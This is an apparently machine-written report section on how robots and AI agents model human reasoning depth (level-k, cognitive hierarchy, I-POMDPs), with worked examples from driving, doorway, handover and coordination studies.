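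The robot's choice depends on its model of the person. Suppose the robot can hold out the mug in two ways, and the person can take it by the handle or the body. Higher numbers mean more discomfort.

| Robot's hold | Person's grip | Cost at handover | Cost at shelf | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle towards the person | handle | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Handle towards the person | body | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Handle to the side | handle | 4 | 6 | 10 |
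| Handle to the side | body | 2 | 3 | 5 |

A robot that expects a perfect collaborator turns the mug's handle towards the person, because it predicts they will take the mug by the body, for a total of 4. A myopic person takes the handle instead, and the total is 10. A robot that expects a myopic person turns the handle to the side, which makes the body the more comfortable grip, and the total is 5. The robot in Dragan's study similarly chose holds for which the most comfortable grip was also a good one for the rest of the task.

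Expecting a myopic person is also safer in this example. If the person does think ahead, turning the handle to the side adds only 1 to the total, whereas wrongly expecting foresight adds 5. But the robot has to know what people find comfortable. If it misjudges this for someone with a stiff wrist, for example, it may steer them towards a painful grip.

### The person best-responds to the robot's plan

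Drivers on the same road do not share a reward. In 2016, Sadigh and colleagues introduced the driver model that Dragan describes, in which the driver's reply to the robot car's plan is

u_H*(u_R) = the plan that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

The car then chooses the plan that works out best for itself once the driver has replied:

u_R* = the plan that maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(u_R))

The regress stops because the modelled driver already has the car's plan and doesn't need to work out how the car chose it. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, call this a very strong assumption because it means the person can read the robot's mind. The car carries out only the first action of its plan, observes what happens and plans again, and the modelled driver receives each new plan.

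These formulas produce the merging described earlier without anyone programming it in, because the driver's best reply to a merging car is to slow down. They also explain why the car sometimes backs up at an intersection. Suppose the car and a driver have both stopped, and the car would gain 5 if the driver went first. While the car's nose is close to the driver's path, going is worth −1 to the driver and waiting is worth 0. If the car reverses slightly, which lowers its reward by 1, going becomes worth 3 to the driver. The planner predicts that the driver will wait if the car stands still and go if it reverses, so reversing is worth 5 − 1 = 4 to the car and standing still is worth 0. A human driver might read the reversing car as a signal to go, but the model contains no signals or beliefs, and the car reverses only because this makes it safer for the driver to cross.

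Dragan reports that in a driving simulator with real people, this car earned a significantly higher reward than a car that treated people as obstacles. The result supports the idea that drivers respond to a car's movements, but it does not show that drivers were better off, because the study measured success by the car's own reward.

The car can also learn about a driver from their reactions. In related work from the same year, Sadigh and colleagues gave the car extra reward for actions expected to reduce its uncertainty about the other person's driving style. The car would edge towards the next lane because an attentive driver would brake and a distracted one would carry on. It would inch forward at a four-way stop for the same reason. Such probing makes sense only if the car expects the driver to react.

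Swamy and colleagues used simulated drivers to examine what happens when the robot's model of the human is wrong. Their robot car had to avoid two trucks by merging in front of a driver in the left-hand lane. They compared a best-response model, which learned the driver's reward from examples, with three neural networks that learned to predict the driver's actions directly. When the simulated driver did best-respond, the best-response model needed the least data. Only one of the networks improved much, and it had examples of the ideal manoeuvre to learn from.

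The model remained useful when the researchers changed the driver so that the model's assumptions were wrong. This was partly luck, because some wrong predictions worked well with a planner that looked only a few steps ahead. In an earlier version of the task, where the car tried to make a driver ahead move over, nearly any wrong prediction led to the right plan, so a robot's success in a task like that is weak evidence that its model of people is accurate.

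In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) note that this line of work also assumes that the robot knows the person's reward or can estimate it beforehand, and that the person always reacts in the same way. But a driver who has met such robot cars many times may stop making room for them.

### The person infers the robot's goal

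A person who cannot see the robot's plan may still guess its goal from its movements. The robot can model them as making the same inference that a Bayesian theory-of-mind planner makes about people. The probability that the person gives to a possible robot goal g_R is then

b_H(g_R) ∝ P(g_R) × exp(R_R(x, u_R; g_R))

where P(g_R) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. To be understood, the robot chooses the movement that gives its true goal the highest probability. Dragan and Srinivasa called such movement legible in 2013.

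Suppose a robot arm is reaching for the right-hand of two bottles. The first part of a direct reach wastes no effort if the goal is the right-hand bottle and 0.5 units if it is the left-hand one. If the bottles seemed equally likely beforehand, the observer gives the right-hand bottle a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)), or about 0.62. Swinging out to the right wastes 0.3 units if the goal is the right-hand bottle and 2 if it is the left-hand one, which raises the probability to exp(−0.3) / (exp(−0.3) + exp(−2)), or about 0.85. The route is slightly longer, but participants in experiments inferred the robot's goal faster from exaggerated movements like this.

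The same approach can make the rest of a plan easier to predict. If a robot has several stops to make, the most efficient first move may leave two sensible ways to continue, while a slightly less efficient move may leave only one. Dragan reports that online and in-person studies suggested people found it easier to coordinate with robots that planned this way.

These robots communicate because their designers reward them for it directly. They don't work out how much the person's understanding will help with the task, so the designer has to decide how much efficiency to give up to communicate. The model also assumes that the observer expects efficient movement and, like Losey and Sadigh's trusting human, takes the robot's actions at face value, never suspecting it of exaggerating.

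Nakahashi and Yamada (2021), in *Balancing Performance and Human Autonomy with Implicit Guidance Agent*, did connect the person's inference to the task. They built three agents that differed only in how they expected the person's target to change:

- The supportive agent expects the person to keep the same target whatever it does.
- The explicit guidance agent expects the person to know the best target already.
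- The implicit guidance agent expects the person to infer its target from its movements and to switch to that target.

The researchers tested the agents with 100 people recruited online in Japan. Each participant worked with an agent to trap one of two moving objects in a maze by approaching it from both sides. The nearer object sometimes had an escape route, which was hard for people to judge but easy for the agent. An agent that expects people to infer its target has a reason to take a detour that makes the target obvious. The implicit guidance agent led participants to the better object while letting them feel they were still making their own decisions. Modeling the person as attending to its actions let the agent correct a poor plan without taking over, but only because it was right about which object to chase.

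### What systems of 2025 and 2026 assume

Recent driving research still uses several of these models. Lin and Tian (2025), in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, survey the field by type of road. They associate motorways with Nash equilibrium and roundabouts with Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a plan and a follower responds to it, as in the best-responding driver model. For merging from a slip road, researchers use Stackelberg games or Bayesian games, in which the car is unsure what kind of driver it faces. At intersections without signals, they use Bayesian games or models with a fixed number of levels. The survey shows which models researchers have found convenient for each type of road, but it is not evidence that drivers reason differently on different roads.

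Assistants that infer a goal still tend to assume that the person ignores them. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the game Minecraft without seeing the blueprint. The possible houses number more than 10^400, whereas earlier work had considered fewer than 20 goals. But their formal model of the person is still P(u_H | x, g), as it was for Fern and colleagues, so the person's action u_H depends only on the state x and the goal g.

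Laidlaw and colleagues focused on making this level-0 person realistic. They compared eight models, some of which simply maximised reward while others imitated recordings of five people. The most successful kind combined imitation with planning. The table compares four of the eight with real people building alone. A lower prediction error means the model predicts people's actions better.

| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes |
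|---|---|---|
| Reward only (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward only (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The models that only maximised reward built much faster than people and predicted them badly. Assistants trained with these models also did worst when paired with the other human models. The researchers therefore used the combined model to train the assistant for their study with 16 participants. This assistant significantly reduced the number of building actions people needed compared with working alone. Participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

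These results show how much an assistant can gain from a better bottom level with no added depth, but not that people ignored the assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues found that their imitation models predicted people better when the models took account of earlier events, which the formal model leaves out. Half of the recordings showed people working with a helper, so the imitation models may have learned some of their reactions to being helped.

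Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use a deeper model, in which a level-3 robot assumes a level-2 person who picks blocks partly to show the robot what the goal is. They prove that in a certain class of tasks, this robot and person are already in equilibrium, so further levels would add nothing. In the doorway game, by contrast, each extra level reverses the robot's choice. The result requires that a single action be enough to identify the person's goal. It would not cover a kitchen with more possible recipes than first moves, because some recipes would share a first move.

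## How deeply do people reason about others, and about machines?

A common reason for stopping at level 1 or 2, which *GOMA* also gives, is that people rarely reason further. Even if that is true, a robot has to reason one level deeper than the person it is predicting, so it matters whether people usually stop at level 1 or level 2. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory games in which people who reason at different levels should make different moves.

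### Games that separate the levels

Hedden and Zhang (2002) used two-player games lasting up to three moves. In a game of this kind, a token starts on square A. The players take turns either moving it to the next square or leaving it where it is, which ends the game. In the example below, each square gives the participant some chance of winning a prize, and the opponent wins it otherwise.

| Square | Who decides there | Participant's chance | Opponent's chance |
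|---|---|---|---|
| A | participant | 60% | 40% |
| B | opponent | 40% | 60% |
| C | participant | 20% | 80% |
| D | nobody, the game ends | 80% | 20% |

A level-0 participant sees only that B is worse than A, and stays at A. A level-1 participant expects a level-0 opponent, who would leave B for the better odds at C. The participant could then move on to D and win 80 per cent of the time, and so leaves A. A level-2 participant expects the opponent to foresee the move to D and stop at B. Leaving A would then cut the participant's chance of winning from 60 to 40 per cent, so the participant stays.

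Hedden and Zhang found that people tended to expect a short-sighted opponent at first, and were slow to change their minds if the opponent looked further ahead. In *Reflexive Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Games*, on the website of MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, Zhang argues that shallow play is not necessarily a failure of reasoning, because people predict their co-players from experience and context and may not expect them to be fully rational. If so, these games measure what people believe about their opponents more than what they can work out.

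In *Modeling Human Recursive Reasoning* (2012), Doshi, Qu and colleagues fitted simplified I-POMDPs to data from several experiments with sequential games. In general-sum games, where both players can gain or lose together, participants reasoned at level 1 or, less often, level 2. In simpler fixed-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, most participants expected a level-1 opponent and so played at level 2.

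Fixed-sum payoffs make a game more competitive, but they also make it easier to follow, because one player's payoff determines the other's. The comparison does not show whether competition or simplicity made people reason further. A person and a robot with a shared goal also have only one payoff to keep track of, so if simplicity explains the deeper reasoning, people might reach level 2 with a helpful robot too. If competition explains it, they might stay at level 1.

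Qu, Doshi and Goodie (2012) examined reasoning one level deeper in *Modeling Deep Strategic Reasoning by Humans in Competitive Games*, using data from longer fixed-sum games. Participants believed they were playing another person, but the opponent followed a set strategy at level 0, 1 or 2. The best reply to a level-2 opponent requires level-3 reasoning, and the data were consistent with people reasoning at that level.

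To match what people did, Qu and colleagues had to make the I-POMDP less rational in two ways. They replaced the best response with noisy rationality, and they weakened the belief update:

new probability ∝ old probability × (probability of the evidence)^γ

With γ = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with γ = 0 the person learns nothing. In the most detailed version of the model, the fitted values of γ ranged from 0.05 to 0.22, depending on the type of opponent. Suppose a participant thinks two models of the opponent are equally likely, then sees a move that is nine times as likely under one of them. Bayes' rule raises the probability of that model to 0.9, but the fitted values raise it only to between 0.53 and 0.62. A robot that predicts one clear action will change a person's view of it will therefore often be wrong.

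Qu and colleagues then compared how well different models predicted the participants' rate of correct choices. The alternative to the I-POMDP was weighted fictitious play, which predicts an opponent's next move from the frequency of past moves, without modeling the opponent's reasoning. The table gives the mean squared error for two of the groups.

| Model of the participant | Level-0 opponent | Level-2 opponent |
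|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.0041 | 0.4502 |
| Fictitious play | 0.0123 | 0.0082 |
| I-POMDP, opponent chooses exactly | 0.0025 | 0.0008 |
| I-POMDP, opponent can slip | 0.0014 | 0.0009 |

Both I-POMDPs did significantly better than random choice. The result against the level-2 opponent is more informative because random choice already had a small error in the other group. Letting the modelled opponent make mistakes helped there, probably because it gave the modelled participant another way to explain an unexpectedly short-sighted move.

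These models are fitted to group averages, with separate settings for each type of opponent. A model can predict people's choices without describing how people make them, and Doshi, Qu and colleagues do not claim that their models are psychologically realistic.

### One average for many games

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) estimated depth of reasoning for many games at once with a cognitive hierarchy model. Their model assumes that people's levels follow a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the average. An average of about 1.5 steps fitted many of the games. At that average, 22 per cent of people are at level 0, 33 per cent are at level 1, 25 per cent are at level 2, and about a fifth reason further.

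The levels in a cognitive hierarchy differ slightly from those in a strict chain. *Improving Quantal Cognitive Hierarchy Model Through Iterative Population Learning* (2023) explains that each player believes the others are spread over all the lower levels in Poisson proportions. If the Poisson average is 1.5, a level-2 player expects 40 per cent of the others to be at level 0 and 60 per cent at level 1.

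The two models predict different choices in a guessing game where everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players pick at random, their average is 50, so a level-1 player picks about 33. In a strict chain, a level-2 player expects everyone to pick 33 and therefore picks 22. In the cognitive hierarchy, a level-2 player expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33 = 40 and picks 27. Someone who picks 27 is therefore at level 2 in the cognitive hierarchy but between levels 1 and 2 in the strict chain.

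The estimate also depends on the assumed level-0 behaviour, as Wright and Leyton-Brown showed with their rules of thumb. An average of 1.5 steps is therefore a useful summary of how people play one-off games under particular assumptions, but a weak basis for fixing the depth of a robot's model.

### Tasks with more to work out than the partner

In the token game, the opponent's reasoning is the only thing a participant doesn't know. A person working next to a robot usually faces other kinds of uncertainty too. Steixner-Kumar, Rusch and colleagues studied this with the tiger game in *Humans depart from optimal computational models of interactive decision-making during competition* (2022). In their version, a growl correctly indicates the tiger's side 70 per cent of the time, and a separate hint about the other player's action is right 80 per cent of the time. Pairs of participants played either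 cooperatively, where they earned most by opening the correct door together, or competitively, where a player earned more by opening the correct door first.

The researchers gave the same growls and hints to two level-1 I-POMDPs, one planning a single step ahead and the other planning two. Both models scored higher than the participants in competition. In cooperation, the participants beat the one-step model and did as well as the two-step model. The table shows how often, on average, each listened before opening a door.

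| Player | Competition | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.23 | 5.16 |
| Level-1 model, one step ahead | 2.15 | 1.92 |
| Level-1 model, two steps ahead | 5.98 | 3.91 |

People rushed when competing and took their time when cooperating, whereas both models listened more in competition. People also predicted the other player less accurately in competition. This seems to contradict the results from the fixed-sum games, in which people reasoned further against a rival. Perhaps competition sharpens reasoning about an opponent when everything else is visible, but makes people rush when they also have to gather evidence.

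The departures from the model also don't provide much evidence about depth. Steixner-Kumar and colleagues also had participants play alone, with nobody to model. With the original payoffs, the best strategy was to listen 7.2 times on average, and people listened 4.8 times. With the penalty for meeting the tiger halved, the best strategy was to listen 2.8 times, and people listened 3.8 times. People collected too little evidence in the first case and too much in the second, though neither case involved theory of mind. They presumably bring the same habits to a task with a partner.

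The trust game has a similar problem, because a trustee who returns a generous share may dislike unequal outcomes or may want the investor to keep sending money in later rounds. Hula and colleagues therefore treat a player's dislike of inequality, planning horizon and depth of reasoning as separate quantities, and use simulated play to show how a researcher could infer them from behaviour. Hundreds of pairs of people, including psychiatric patients, have played the game. Earlier analyses that assumed players planned only two rounds ahead may have attributed generosity to kindness when players were actually planning further ahead.

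There is better evidence that people model each other at all. In a public goods game, each player decides how much of an endowment to put into a common pot, which grows and is then shared equally. With four players and a pot that doubles, each unit contributed brings the group two units but returns only half a unit to the contributor. Vallam, Ahuja and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Particle Allocation to Solve Interactive POMDP Models for Social Decision Making*, collected data from people playing this game repeatedly. An I-POMDP that modelled the other players as decision-makers predicted contributions more accurately than an ordinary POMDP. Their method also learned faster by allocating more computation to players who were hard to predict, as the researchers suggest people do. The more accurate predictions are evidence against modelling people as level 0 in such a game, but they don't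 show how far above level 0 people reason.

### Do people reason about machines in the same way?

The participants in Qu and colleagues' data thought their opponent was human. People who know they are dealing with a machine may expect it to behave differently. In *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, Brooks and Szafir (2019) looked for signs of such expectations in how people move. For example, someone may walk close to a robot arm if they are sure it will stay over its box, but will keep their distance if they think it might swing out.

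Brooks and Szafir recruited 102 people online to steer a character across a grid, past a virtual robot, to one of three goals. In different rounds the robot stood still, moved at random, headed for the participant's starting point or chased the participant. Participants knew which behaviour to expect because they read a description, practised, and had to predict one of the robot's moves correctly before they could begin.

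The researchers modelled each participant as a noisily rational level-1 planner who believed one of these four descriptions. An observer reasons at level 2 when it infers which description the participant believes. Suppose a person takes a wide detour with probability 0.7 if they expect the robot to chase them and 0.2 if they expect it to stand still. If both beliefs seemed equally likely beforehand, a single detour raises the probability of the first belief from 0.5 to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2), or about 0.78. A detour to the left may also mean that the person's goal is on the left, so Brooks and Szafir developed a way to estimate the belief and the goal together.

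The participants' movements carried information about what they believed, though inferences from them could be noisy. The study shows that people plan around what they expect a machine to do, which a level-0 model leaves out. It is less clear how well the method would work outside the experiment, because Brooks and Szafir made sure that participants' beliefs were correct and assumed that those beliefs stayed the same throughout a round. A visitor to a warehouse may arrive with a mistaken idea of a robot and revise it while there.

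Researchers can use language models to test whether people expect deeper reasoning from a machine than from a person. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had the same people play the guessing game for money against other people and against language models. The participants chose significantly lower numbers against the language models. Barak and Costa-Gomes attribute the difference mainly to more people choosing zero, the game's equilibrium, which guesses approach as reasoning gets deeper.

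This supports Zhang's view of shallow play. The participants' ability to reason did not change between games, so the lower numbers must have come from their expectations of the opponent. A robot that relies on depth measured when people play each other may therefore underestimate how deeply the same people reason when they face a machine they think is clever.

The participants' explanations complicate this. Most of those who chose zero against language models, in games where zero was not safe against every choice the others might make, expected the models to reason to the equilibrium. Another 36 per cent expected the models to cooperate, although nobody gains from cooperating in this game. These groups contained only six and four people, and Barak and Costa-Gomes note that three of the four had high reasoning ability. An analyst who inferred levels from the chosen numbers alone would credit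 all ten with very deep reasoning, when some had only guessed that the models would cooperate.

People have some reason to expect language models to think ahead. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, compared how people and several leading language models played rock-paper-scissors against opponents with fixed weaknesses. The researchers used AlphaEvolve, a program-search tool, to model how each of them played, and concluded that the best language models can play more deeply than people.

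People may also expect the same behavior from a machine and a human but treat them differently. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) found that people expected AI partners to be as cooperative as human ones but cooperated less with them, though only when this served their own interests. Participants felt guilty about exploiting humans but not AI. The nine experiments used four classic economic games and a new one about reciprocity. Karpus and colleagues warn that people might exploit self-driving cars and robot co-workers in the same way.

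A driver might expect a human driver and a robot car to brake equally readily, but cut in front of only the robot car because there is nobody inside to offend. In an I-POMDP, this difference lies in the rewards in the driver's frame, so adding a level of reasoning to the robot's model would not capture it. A planner that learned drivers' rewards from traffic between humans would predict more courtesy than its car receives.

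### Does a person have a level?

A robot could estimate a person's depth of reasoning once and keep using the estimate if depth were a stable trait. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2012) compared the same people's levels across games. The levels were fairly consistent within one family of similar games, but in another they had virtually no correlation from game to game, and even the ranking of participants from shallow to deep changed. Tests of strategic intelligence generally did not correlate with a person's level either. Georganas and colleagues suggest that reasoning in levels is one of many heuristics and that only some situations trigger it. An estimate made while someone cooks with a robot might therefore be of little use when they meet it in a corridor.

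Some behaviour that looks like reasoning about a partner may be a simple habit. In matching pennies, two players each choose a side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match and the other if they differ. *Estimating the Use of Higher-Order Theory of Mind Using Computational Agents* compared the play of children and adults with that of simulated agents. Many people appeared to use theory of mind, but the analysis also often classified them as only reacting to the previous round. The two can be impossible to tell apart, because a player who always picks what would have won last time makes the same moves as a level-1 player who expects the opponent to repeat their last move.

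The token game has the same weakness, since level-0 and level-2 participants both stay at A. Researchers can tell the two levels apart by asking participants what they expect the opponent to do, as Qu and colleagues' data allowed. A robot that only watches a person stay at A would need to see them in other situations to tell which level fits.

Researchers also measure depth with questions about stories, such as what one character believes that another character knows. Nguyen, Flagg and Gonzalez (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Human Decision Making*, gave people a questionnaire with up to five nested mental states, along with tests of empathy, spatial reasoning and other skills. The same people played repeated rounds of rock-paper-scissors against bots or other humans. The nested-reasoning score was the only individual measure related to how well they played, and the relationship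 was moderate. People who can follow a long chain of beliefs in a story may not use one when deciding what to do.

Even the story questions may overstate how deeply people can reason about others. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about language models, but its objection applies to people too. Suppose a question asks where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four saw someone move the cake, and each knows that the others saw it, the answer is where the cake went. The paper defines a question's effective order as the number of separate events needed to settle its successive layers of belief. In one widely used test, 89 of 120 fourth-order questions had an effective order of only one or two.

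You and colleagues then wrote stories in which every layer depended on a different event. The average accuracy of four leading language models fell from 73.5 per cent on first-order questions to 20 per cent on fourth-order ones. In a small pilot, people who could not reread the stories answered 6.7 per cent of the fourth-order questions correctly, compared with 41.7 per cent of similar questions that allowed a shortcut. Memory must account for part of the difficulty, but the gap between the two kinds of question agrees with a finding they cite from Wilson and colleagues (2023) that people did much worse on nested questions once they could no longer answer them using only part of the chain.

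These results suggest that people avoid deep nesting where they can, often by noticing what everyone has seen. In the earlier example of the green lamp, the person can assume that both of them know the colour, without any nested reasoning. If the robot was facing the other way, the person has to keep its view separate from their own. If the robot later saw the lamp in a mirror without the person noticing, the robot has a further layer to track. The depth a robot needs may therefore depend less on a fixed human limit than on how much its information differs from the person's.

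## What happens when robot and person reason to mismatched depths?

The same person may reason to different depths in different situations, so a robot that reasons to a fixed depth will sometimes misjudge the person it meets. In the doorway game, the level-1 robot always waits and the level-2 robot always goes, so the robot's payoff depends on how deeply the person coming the other way reasons.

| Robot | Level-0 person (goes with probability 0.9) | Level-1 person (waits) | Level-2 person (goes) |
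|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (waits) | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Level 2 (goes) | −8.2 | 8 | −10 |
| Level 3 (waits) | 9 | 0 | 10 |

The level-2 robot does well only with a level-1 person, the kind its model describes. It will probably collide with a level-0 person and certainly with a level-2 person. The level-1 robot's worst result is a standstill. More depth therefore doesn't consistently make a robot safer or riskier, since the level-3 robot behaves exactly like the level-1 robot.

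To get through the doorway, one agent must go while the other waits, so the pair needs complementary levels, meaning levels that lead to opposite choices. Neighbouring levels are complementary because the deeper reasoner predicts the other correctly. Two level-1 agents both wait and two level-2 agents both go, so neither pair gets through.

### How sure does the robot have to be?

A robot may be unsure whether the person is at level 0 or level 1. If p is the probability it gives to level 1, then

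value of going = 8p − 8.2(1 − p) = 16.2p − 8.2

value of waiting = 0p + 9(1 − p) = 9 − 9p

Going is better only if 25.2p is more than 17.2, so p must be above about 0.68. The threshold is higher than one half because going by mistake is worse than waiting by mistake. Going when the person is at level 0 leaves the robot 17.2 worse off than waiting would, while waiting when the person is at level 1 leaves it only 8 worse off than going would.

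This threshold also makes a level-2 robot act differently under the strict chain of levels than under the cognitive hierarchy. In the strict chain, the robot is certain that the person is at level 1, so it goes. In a cognitive hierarchy with an average of 1.5 steps, it gives level 1 a probability of only 0.6, so it waits. It would go only if the average were above about 2.15.

Neither robot considers that the person might be at level 2. If the person could only be at level 1 or level 2, the robot would need to assign level 1 a probability above 0.71 before going. A robot may be able to estimate a person's level by watching them for long enough, but in the doorway it has to choose before it has seen the person act.

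### Pairs that differ only in level

The same pattern appears in simulated traffic. *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) models cars that reason at different levels and meet three at a time at a crossroads, a T-junction and a roundabout, all without signals. A level-0 car treats the others as stationary obstacles, so it drives as if everyone will keep out of its way. A level-1 car expects the others to drive like that and is cautious, while a level-2 car expects them to be cautious and pushes ahead.

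Three level-1 cars could get stuck at the T-junction, each yielding to the others, and three level-2 cars could collide at any of the three junctions. Mixed groups of level-1 and level-2 cars generally avoided both problems. Tian and colleagues chose the starting positions to produce these failures, which did not happen every time. Each car replanned every quarter of a second, but this did not prevent the deadlock, just as replanning does not help a robot and a person who are both waiting at the doorway.

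Language-model agents show the pattern even more sharply. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to create agents at levels 0, 1 and 2. In one game, two agents each choose A or B for 15 rounds and earn 5 points whenever their choices differ. The researchers started each game with the agents uncoordinated.

Suppose both agents have just chosen A. A level-0 agent switches to B. A level-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays with A. A level-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches. Two agents at the same level therefore keep making the same move as each other, and so do a level-0 agent and a level-2 agent.

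Mu and colleagues also tested the agents on a narrow grid, where one had to step aside for the other, and in a version of the cooking game Overcooked, where two cooks make soup together. Ranges in the table cover both ways of assigning the agents to the two positions.

| Levels of the pair | Choice game (points out of 75) | Narrow grid (steps, limit 30) | Cooking (steps, limit 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
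| 0 and 0 | 0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 30.0 | 96.4 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 30.0 | 83.5 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 29.9–30.0 | 95.0–99.1 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 7.1–8.1 | 43.8–44.2 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 7.1–7.9 | 48.9–51.0 |

In these results, the agents in the choice game could remember only the previous round. When they could see how often their partner had chosen each option so far, some mismatched pairs occasionally succeeded by chance, but none averaged more than 22 points.

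The effect was much weaker when Mu and colleagues added a third option to the choice game and made the agents' choices more random. The mismatched pairs then averaged between 40.5 and 66 points. The pairing of levels 1 and 2, which had scored perfectly before, averaged 46.5 points in one arrangement and 61 in the other. Because the researchers made both changes at once, the result does not show which mattered more. It suggests that mismatched levels do most harm when few combinations of actions work and both partners choose precisely. Few combinations work at a narrow doorway, for example, while most pairs of paths are safe in a wide corridor.

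### The right level with the wrong contents

In these simulations, an agent that assumes the right level also has an exact model of how a partner at that level behaves, which a robot lacks when it meets a person. Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez (2025), in *Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind*, tested whether complementary levels still help when one partner is human.

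In their task, a medic and a firefighter each choose one of two rooms in a burning building, without communicating. The firefighter can suppress the flames for the medic if they pick the same room. Suppose the rooms are equally far away and equally hot. The medic can rescue 20 people alone and the firefighter 27, but with the firefighter's help, the medic can rescue 52. If each room holds 100 victims, the pair save 79 by going to the same room and 47 by splitting up. If each room holds only 30, they save 30 together and 47 apart. The second case resembles the doorway because each partner needs to do what the other does not.

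Seow and colleagues built their agents on instance-based learning, a theory of how people decide from experience. The agent stores past choices and their outcomes, and estimates an option's value by averaging the outcomes of similar choices, with more weight on recent and frequent ones. The researchers number levels one higher than this report does, so their L1 agent, which ignores its partner, is level 0 here, and their L2 agent is level 1. In simulations, pairs with one agent at each level clearly did best when the partners had to split up. They had a smaller advantage when the partners had to go to the same room, and none when one room was better whatever the partner did.

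The researchers then recruited 240 people online and analysed the results of 194. Each person played 90 rounds with one of four artificial partners. The researchers hid the partner's choices so that people would have little basis for reasoning above level 0. Teams with a level-1 agent did no better than teams with a level-0 agent, even though the level-1 agent should have been the better match for people reasoning at level 0. On a scale from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible), teams with a level-1 agent averaged 0.64 and teams with a level-0 agent averaged 0.65. Teams with a random partner averaged 0.54 and teams with an optimal partner averaged 0.86, so a better partner could have raised scores considerably.

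The likely reason is that the level-1 agent predicted people badly. With standard settings, its model of learning matched their choices at most 65 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing between two rooms. Fitting the settings to each person raised the model's accuracy to 80 per cent. Seow and colleagues then replayed people's recorded choices alongside agents with the fitted settings, and the level-1 agent gained some advantage in the rounds where the partners had to split up. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the researchers had fitted the model to the same choices it was now predicting, and the recorded choices could not change in response to a partner that behaved differently.

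Other explanations are possible. People may have imagined what their partner would do even though they could not see it, which would put them at level 1. Their bonus also depended only on the rounds in which one room was always better, so they had no financial reason to coordinate in the other rounds.

A wrong model can also be harmless, as it often was when Swamy and colleagues simulated eight kinds of driver who broke the assumptions of their best-response model. Some had blind spots, for example, while others looked only one step ahead, could not accelerate or turn as sharply, or swerved whenever the robot car angled slightly towards their lane. The car got a higher reward with the drivers who looked only one step ahead and those with lower limits on acceleration and turning than with the driver its model described, because they were slower, which made merging easier.

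In the most revealing case, an aggressive driver tried to stay in front of the robot car, and the model wrongly predicted that this driver would slow down a good deal. The car's planner looked only five steps ahead, and merging was not worthwhile over such a short period. The wrong prediction made it look worthwhile, so the car merged. The error thus compensated for the planner's short horizon, and over the whole drive the car earned more reward than one using a neural network trained on the driver's behaviour.

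Swamy and colleagues warn that the two errors could make each other worse in another setting. They also measured success by the robot car's own reward, so a merge could count as successful even if the car cut in front of someone trying hard to prevent it. To know whether a model of people is good enough, a designer has to check how often it predicts correctly, what decisions it leads to, and who benefits from those decisions.

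### Partners who adapt without limit

A robot could try to learn from experience which of its actions work, without assuming anything about how people reason, but the person may be learning about the robot at the same time. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, prove that no learning method can guarantee cooperation with every adaptive partner.

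Suppose a robot and an unforgiving person repeatedly choose left or right, and the robot earns 2 if they match and 0 if they do not. The person also has a safe option that gives the robot 1 whatever it does. One possible person goes left until the robot first goes right, then takes the safe option forever. Another goes right until the robot first goes left, then does the same. Whichever way the robot goes first, it would permanently end cooperation with one of them. The best it can do is pick a side at random and stick to it, which earns an expected 1.5 per round with either person. It would earn 2 per round if it knew in advance which person it faced.

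The main theorem covers partners who forgive. Whatever the robot has done before, if it now commits to one option for good, its long-run average will be the same as if it had chosen that option from the start. The robot has N options and earns 1 whenever the person picks the same one. For any learning method, Loftin and Oliehoek construct a forgiving partner who defeats it:

- If the robot eventually settles on one option, the partner acts at random until it has almost certainly done so. From then on the partner cooperates only on the option where the robot was least likely to settle.
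- If the robot never stops experimenting, the partner works out how long it is likely to stay with each option, and starts cooperating only after that time has passed.

Combining the two constructions also covers methods that might do either. Whatever method the robot uses, there is a forgiving partner with whom it loses at least about ½((N − 2)/N)² per round compared with the best single option, where N is the number of options. This minimum is about 0.06 with three options and 0.32 with ten, and it approaches 0.5 as N grows.

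Such a partner is a worst case, because they would have to know the robot's learning method in detail. For methods that might either settle or keep experimenting, the partner's strategy may be impossible for any computer to carry out. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable learner could succeed with every computable partner who forgives.

The problem can arise with ordinary partners, though. Suppose a person predicts the robot from how often it has made each choice, and the robot has gone left 100 times. If it now tries going right, the person will keep preparing for left until the robot has gone right more than 100 times. A trial of 50 rounds would wrongly suggest that going right never works. A fair trial therefore has to be longer when the two have worked together for longer.

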